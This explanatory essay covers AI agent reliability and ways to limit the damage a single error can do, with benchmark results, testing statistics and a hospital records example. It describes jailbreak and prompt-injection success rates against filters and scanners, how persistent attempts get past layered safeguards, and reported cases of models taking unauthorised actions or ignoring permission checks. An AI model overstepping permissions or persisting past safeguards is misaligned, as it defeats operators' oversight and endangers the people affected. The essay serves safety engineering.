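The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times.

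Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and less on GAIA than on τ-bench. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, even with random word choice turned off wherever possible. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that the next one will succeed. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when given reworded instructions.

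The safety results were better. In the airline tasks, a judge model checked for violations such as unauthorised changes to a booking, wrong payments and skipped identity checks. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem in every model.

The researchers leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could still get a high score. They treat safety as a separate requirement that an agent has to meet however well it does on the other measures.

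This is a sensible choice, but their safety score is an average. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. A minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1, so an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks. The researchers also report frequency and average severity separately, and an operator should look at both.

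The tests are also much too small to measure a catastrophic error rate. Even if all 130 runs (five attempts at each of 26 tasks) were clean and independent, the violation rate could still be as high as 2.3% under the 3/*n* rule. Rabanser and colleagues think that tests like theirs could have revealed the weakness behind the Replit deletion beforehand. That is plausible for an error that recurs often, but not for one that happens once in a million actions.

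The most recent models in the study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and their successors may well be more reliable. The researchers argue that reliability still needs to be measured separately. In their view, the claim that capable enough models will become reliable anyway holds only as accuracy approaches 100%, and current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. People also give better models more work. If *q* falls to a tenth while people give agents ten times as many actions, the total risk stays about the same.

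### Targets in aviation and industry

Engineers in other fields set explicit limits on catastrophic failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite American aviation's target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If the agent in the first example acted once a minute, its one-in-a-million risk per action would amount to 60,000 times that hourly rate.

They also cite Safety Integrity Level 4, the strictest level in a widely used industrial standard, and give its limit as a dangerous failure probability below one in 100,000. They don't say whether that limit applies to each use or each hour of operation, which makes a large difference. If a plant needs its emergency valve once a year, a per-use limit would mean about one failure in 100,000 years, while a per-hour limit would mean about one in 11 years. The aviation target is 10,000 times stricter than the per-hour limit, but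 it isn't directly comparable to the per-use limit.

An AI agent has no obvious unit of this kind. One hour of flight is much like another, but an agent may spend one hour summarising emails and the next changing a company's payroll. Rabanser and colleagues point out that classical reliability engineering requires a clear definition of failure, a known pattern of use and fixed operating conditions, and that agents currently lack all three.

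Nobody could confirm the aviation target just by flying aircraft and counting catastrophes. By the 3/*n* rule, that would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. Engineers also have to analyse how the parts can fail and calculate the risk of a dangerous combination of failures.

The same approach can make testing an AI system far more practical. Suppose that a catastrophe requires both a wrong action by the AI and the failure of a separate safeguard. If each happens at most once in 10,000 actions and they are independent, both will happen together at most once in 100 million. The tester can check each part with about 30,000 trials without a failure, while testing the whole system would take about 300 million. But if the two failures share a cause, as several did in the Ohio blackout, the combined risk could be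 as high as one in 10,000.

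## How to reduce what one error can do

An operator who can't show that catastrophic errors are rare enough can try to make them rarer, or can change the deployment so that an error does less damage.

Limiting the damage an error can do is usually a better place to start than reducing the error rate, because a limit is easier to check. A technician can confirm in an afternoon that an agent's password doesn't open the backups, but showing that catastrophic errors are rare enough can take hundreds of millions of trials. The limit also holds if an attacker finds an input that makes the model err every time.

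Making errors rarer works better than restricting what a system may do when the useful action is also the dangerous one. A surgical robot has to cut, so a limit strict enough to make it harmless would also prevent it from doing surgery. Reliability also matters more for omissions, such as an alarm that fails to sound, because restrictions can't make a system act.

### Redwood's attempt to make failures rarer

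In *adversarial training*, people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail, and developers then train the model on those inputs. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a test at Redwood Research of whether this could make failures extremely rare. The task was simple: a language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one. Any new sentence that injured a character or made an existing injury worse served as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

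A second model acted as a filter and scored each proposed sentence for injury. If the score was above a strict threshold, the system discarded the sentence and tried again. The researchers then attacked the filter in three ways:

- Contractors wrote injurious passages by hand that the filter scored as safe.
- GPT-3, an early large language model, reworded those passages to produce more examples.
- Contractors rewrote other injurious passages with a tool that highlighted the words affecting the score most and suggested replacements.

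They trained a new version of the filter with the examples from each type of attack added in turn.

Without a filter, about 2.4% of the sentences introduced an injury. The original filter, before any adversarial training, reduced this to about 0.003%, or one sentence in 33,000. The fully trained version reached 0.002%, but the difference could easily be chance, because each filter missed two of the 2,447 injurious sentences in the test. Nearly all of the roughly 800-fold improvement therefore came from an ordinary filter with a strict threshold.

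At its strict threshold, the filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, yet human raters liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones, since a story can continue in many acceptable ways. But an agent often needs one particular command to finish a job, and few users would tolerate a filter that blocked a quarter of the agent's correct commands.

Adversarial training did make the filter harder to attack. Ziegler and colleagues report that the average time a contractor needed to fool it rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the rewriting tool, and from 20 to 44 without it. That might put off a casual attacker, but 44 minutes is not long for someone who wants to cause a catastrophe.

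Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for a much lower failure rate, and adversarial training had not measurably reduced failures on ordinary stories. He also thought other kinds of attack would probably still work. The filter was a small model even by 2022 standards, so the experiment is weak evidence about what larger models can achieve.

### How far the defences have come

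Filters now interfere much less with legitimate work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Anthropic developed against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. A quick check screens every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate check. The filter flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, down from 0.38% for its predecessor. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight of the test's dangerous questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. But in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated technique that produces such general-purpose jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

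Breaking a well-defended model also takes far more work than it used to. UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart, though it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Protection varies by type of content and by model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours to break, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported that two of four leading models withstood every attack up to an estimated cost of $14,000, while the other two each broke for under $300.

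More capable models do not automatically resist attacks better. Davies found that scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and attributed gains in resistance to investment in safeguards. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that two types of automated attack succeeded 2.72% of the time against Claude Fable 5 but 8.19% against its successor, Fable 5.1. An operator who upgrades to a newer model may therefore lose some protection.

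Training methods have improved too. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports that one method cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks on a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 62.6% to zero. The test was small, so the true rate could be almost 4%, and on another model the rate fell only from 73.5% to 11.2%. Training against one type of attack may also do little against another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that training models to withstand altered words did not reliably help them withstand inserted text, and sometimes made them more vulnerable to it.

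For an agent with access to important systems, prompt injection is the more relevant test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, and every model failed sometimes, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

An agent can look much safer against a fixed set of attacks than against an attacker that has practised. Anthropic's September 2026 safety report on Fable 5.1 says that attacks from a fixed collection succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. Anthropic also tested an automated attacker that had practised on the same 40 coding scenarios against earlier models. Given 200 attempts at each scenario, it succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40. That number fell to 18 when Anthropic added scanners that look for hidden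 instructions in whatever the agent reads.

Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely know the target so well or get so many attempts. But 18 of 40 scenarios is still too many for an operator who cannot tolerate a single successful attack. The tests also don't measure how often an agent makes a catastrophic mistake without an attacker, so even a perfect score would not show that it is safe from accidents.

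### Six limits on the damage

OpenAI's guidance on prompt injection assumes that some attacks will get through. According to the security company Penligent, the guidance advises developers to design systems so that successful manipulation has a limited effect. The same approach works for accidents, and most of the methods are older than AI.

*Narrow permissions* prevent an agent from damaging anything its job doesn't require it to touch. PocketOS's agent lacked a token limited in this way. Working out what the job requires takes time, and mistakes interrupt the work. Permissions also tend to grow, because someone grants a little more access each time the agent can't finish a task, and nobody has a reason to remove it afterwards. Some permissions are more dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read private files and send email can leak the files.

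*Reversible actions and backups* protect against deletion and corruption. A system can keep the old version of every record it changes and move deleted files to a holding area for a month. This takes storage, and it can conflict with a legal duty to erase personal data. Backups can fail if the agent is able to delete them too, if nobody has tried restoring one, or if the error goes unnoticed until the last good copy has expired. Neither measure can undo the leak of a secret or the effects of a drug that a nurse has already given.

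*Delays* give people time to cancel an action before it takes effect. Companies can also delay the release of a whole system. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting its staff use a new model widely as an agent. Delays slow work, and they don't help if nobody checks for problems during them. Knight Capital's unread emails show how easily that happens.

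*Rate limits* cap how much an agent can change in a given time, which stops a repeated error from spreading faster than people can respond. They also slow down legitimate bulk work, such as moving an archive to a new system. The limit has to cover the total amount changed by all copies of the agent. A limit of ten commands a minute gives little protection if one command can erase a million records, and a limit on each copy does little if a thousand copies are running.

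*Confirmation by a second party* catches errors that another person or program can recognise, but it is also the measure most likely to become less effective over time. Suppose an agent asks an employee to approve 200 actions a day. At two minutes each, checking them properly would take nearly seven hours. The employee has other work, and almost every request is fine, so they soon spend five seconds on each and approve it out of habit. The company may still give the agent more authority because an approval step exists.

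An employee checks each request more carefully when the agent asks for approval less often. If the agent asks only about the ten riskiest actions each day, spending the same two minutes on each takes 20 minutes. The company can also mix in a few requests that it knows are wrong and count how many the employee approves. An automated reviewer doesn't get bored, and Anthropic says Claude Code now uses one by default to block potentially dangerous commands. But if the reviewer has the same blind spots as the agent, it may approve the agent's mistakes. An agent that asks a mentor for help has a similar problem, because it has to recognise which decisions are risky.

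*Manual override* lets people stop the agent and do the work themselves. It limits errors that continue over time, but it can't stop a nine-second deletion. It requires someone on duty who knows when to use it and can still do the job by hand, and such people become harder to find the longer the agent has been doing the job. Stopping an agent halfway through a change can also leave the records in a worse state than finishing the change or never starting it.

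### An agent that keeps a hospital's records

Suppose a hospital with 400,000 patient records uses an AI agent to merge duplicates, update medication lists and correct allergy entries. To get it working quickly, the IT department gives it an administrator's password. The hospital then adds the six measures one at a time:

| Measure added | Worst single action | What staff can do about it |
|---|---|---|
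| None | Deletes every record and the backups | Rebuild what they can from paper and memory |
| Narrow permissions: it can edit certain fields but can't delete records or reach backups | Clears the allergy list of every patient | Restore last night's backup in six hours and lose the day's entries |
| A history of every edit | Clears the allergy list of every patient | Reverse the agent's edits in minutes, once they notice |
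| A rate limit of 50 records an hour across all copies | Clears the allergy lists of 50 patients | Reverse the edits in minutes, once they notice |
| A one-hour delay before any allergy disappears | Clears 50 lists an hour later | Cancel the change before a doctor sees it, if an alert reaches them |
| A pharmacist's approval for each removal | Removes one patient's allergies, if the pharmacist wrongly approves | Correct the entry, if they notice before the patient gets the drug |
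| A switch that stops the agent | Removes one patient's allergies, if the pharmacist wrongly approves | Correct the entry and stop the agent before it makes another mistake |

Narrow permissions and the edit history remove most of the danger to the records. The rate limit and the pharmacist do more to protect the patients, since a doctor could prescribe penicillin to an allergic patient in the minutes before anyone reverses a mistaken edit. The narrow permissions should also stop the agent from sending records outside the hospital, because a backup can't undo a leak.

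The delay should apply only to removals, because a new warning has to appear at once if a patient has just had a severe reaction to a drug. A false warning can also do harm by keeping a patient from the best antibiotic, but a doctor can see and question it, which isn't possible with a warning that is missing.

After these changes, one action can no longer cause mass harm in this hospital, but it can still kill a patient. Suppose the agent removes 20 allergy entries a day, or 7,300 a year, and one removal in 1,000 is wrong. If the pharmacist catches nine in ten of these errors, about 0.7 a year get through. If one in 100 of those leads to serious harm, the hospital can expect such a case about once every 137 years. If the pharmacist approves out of habit and catches only three in ten, it can expect one about every 20 years.

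Once the limits are in place, it makes sense to work on the error rate. Reducing the agent's wrong removals from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 would make serious harm ten times rarer, and the hospital could verify the lower rate with about 30,000 trials without an error on a copy of old records. Without the limits, the hospital would have had to show that the agent almost never did anything that could destroy the whole database, which would have taken far more testing.

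None of the six measures helps much if the agent fails to record a new allergy, because an omission doesn't exceed any limit or require anyone's approval. The hospital would need either a more reliable agent or a separate check, such as comparing each doctor's notes with the allergy list.

### Is it just ordinary engineering?

The sceptics could reasonably point out that nothing in the hospital example depends on a breakthrough in AI. Banks limit how much one clerk can transfer, and factories put guards on machines. If an incoherent failure is dangerous only when someone has given an unreliable system too much power, the solution is to give it less power, which engineers already know how to do.

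The claim that ordinary precautions can limit the damage from one error is largely right for a single careful operator, but people don't always take those precautions. Knight Capital, for example, had a limit and never enforced it.

Organizations have reasons not to adopt these measures. Suppose one hospital uses all six, while its competitor leaves the agent with the administrator's password and runs a 1% risk of disaster each year. The competitor has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a disaster. If it does, it will have had lower costs and faster records for a decade, and the careful hospital's managers will have trouble showing that their pharmacist's time was well spent. The competitor also keeps the savings, while its patients bear much of the harm if something goes wrong.

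AI developers face a similar choice. Ziegler told Filan that if safety techniques make a system less capable, there is a strong incentive to cut corners for money or power. A recent example of reduced capability comes from a model that Anthropic sells as Claude Fable 5.1 and, with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5.1. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, because of safeguards against cyberattacks, even though the tasks did not involve any. Five points is a small loss in exchange for protection against a serious attack, but a customer choosing between the two products may see only the lower score.

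In some settings, waiting is dangerous. The last stage of the 2003 blackout spread too fast for a committee to approve each response. Suppose an AI requests approval to cut power to one district to save the rest of the grid. If one such command in 1,000 is wrong, and a wrong one costs $50 million, even a perfect reviewer saves an average of only $50,000 per command. If waiting for the review adds an average of $200,000 in damage, requiring approval does more harm than good.

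The grid operator can still limit the size of the action. It might let the AI disconnect up to 100 megawatts at once, never including a hospital, and require approval for anything larger. But if the emergency requires disconnecting 1,500 megawatts, as the one in Ohio did, the cap could cause the blackout. The operator then has to accept a large possible error or make errors rarer, which engineers don't yet know how to do reliably.

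An operator's limits also don't cover other operators' sites. If 1,000 hospitals used the agent in the example, about seven patients a year in total would be seriously harmed, even with careful pharmacists. A faulty update could make every copy misread the same allergy code on the same morning. With a limit of 50 records an hour at each hospital, the copies could propose up to 50,000 wrong changes in the first hour, and pharmacists everywhere would have a large number of requests to check just when they most needed to read them carefully. Only the company that supplies the agent could limit this, for instance by sending the update to ten hospitals first.

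### When the system is pursuing a goal

Ziegler and colleagues expected accidental mistakes to become less common as AI improves, and deliberate misbehaviour to become more worrying. Ziegler also thinks the worst catastrophes would require a specific, coherent set of actions that a system is very unlikely to take by accident. This view supports sceptics who doubt that an incoherent failure could lead to AI takeover. It also means that an operator who has guarded against accidents may still be exposed to the greater danger.

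Limits work well against random slips partly because slips occur independently of them. If the pharmacist misses one wrong removal in ten, about one slip in ten gets through. A system pursuing a goal may respond to a refusal by trying something else, so its chance of success depends more on the weakest safeguard than on the average one. A delay or a rate limit may only slow it down, and a reviewer who judges each request separately may not see their combined effect.

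Persistence makes a system more likely to get past safeguards, even if it has no strategy and learns nothing from its failures. If four independent safeguards each miss one error in ten, a single error has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past all four. With 10,000 independent attempts, the chance of getting past them at least once is 63%.

Current models already show some of this persistence on tasks people give them. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models when its only assignment was to complete a cybersecurity test. The institute had switched off the filters meant to block such actions, and nothing real was at risk. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report, notes that Mythos 5.1 sometimes did not respect permission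 checks when trying to finish a task. Both cases are reasons not to assume that a model will treat a refusal as final, though neither is evidence of a hidden long-term goal.

Operators can pause the agent and read its record when a safeguard blocks an action. In the example above, if each failed attempt had a 50% chance of leading people to end the effort, the system's chance of ever getting past the four safeguards would fall from 63% to about 0.02%. But harmless slips would also stop the agent, perhaps several times a day. And pausing can't undo irreparable harm from an attempt that gets through, which is a good reason to assess reversible and irreversible threats separately, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does.
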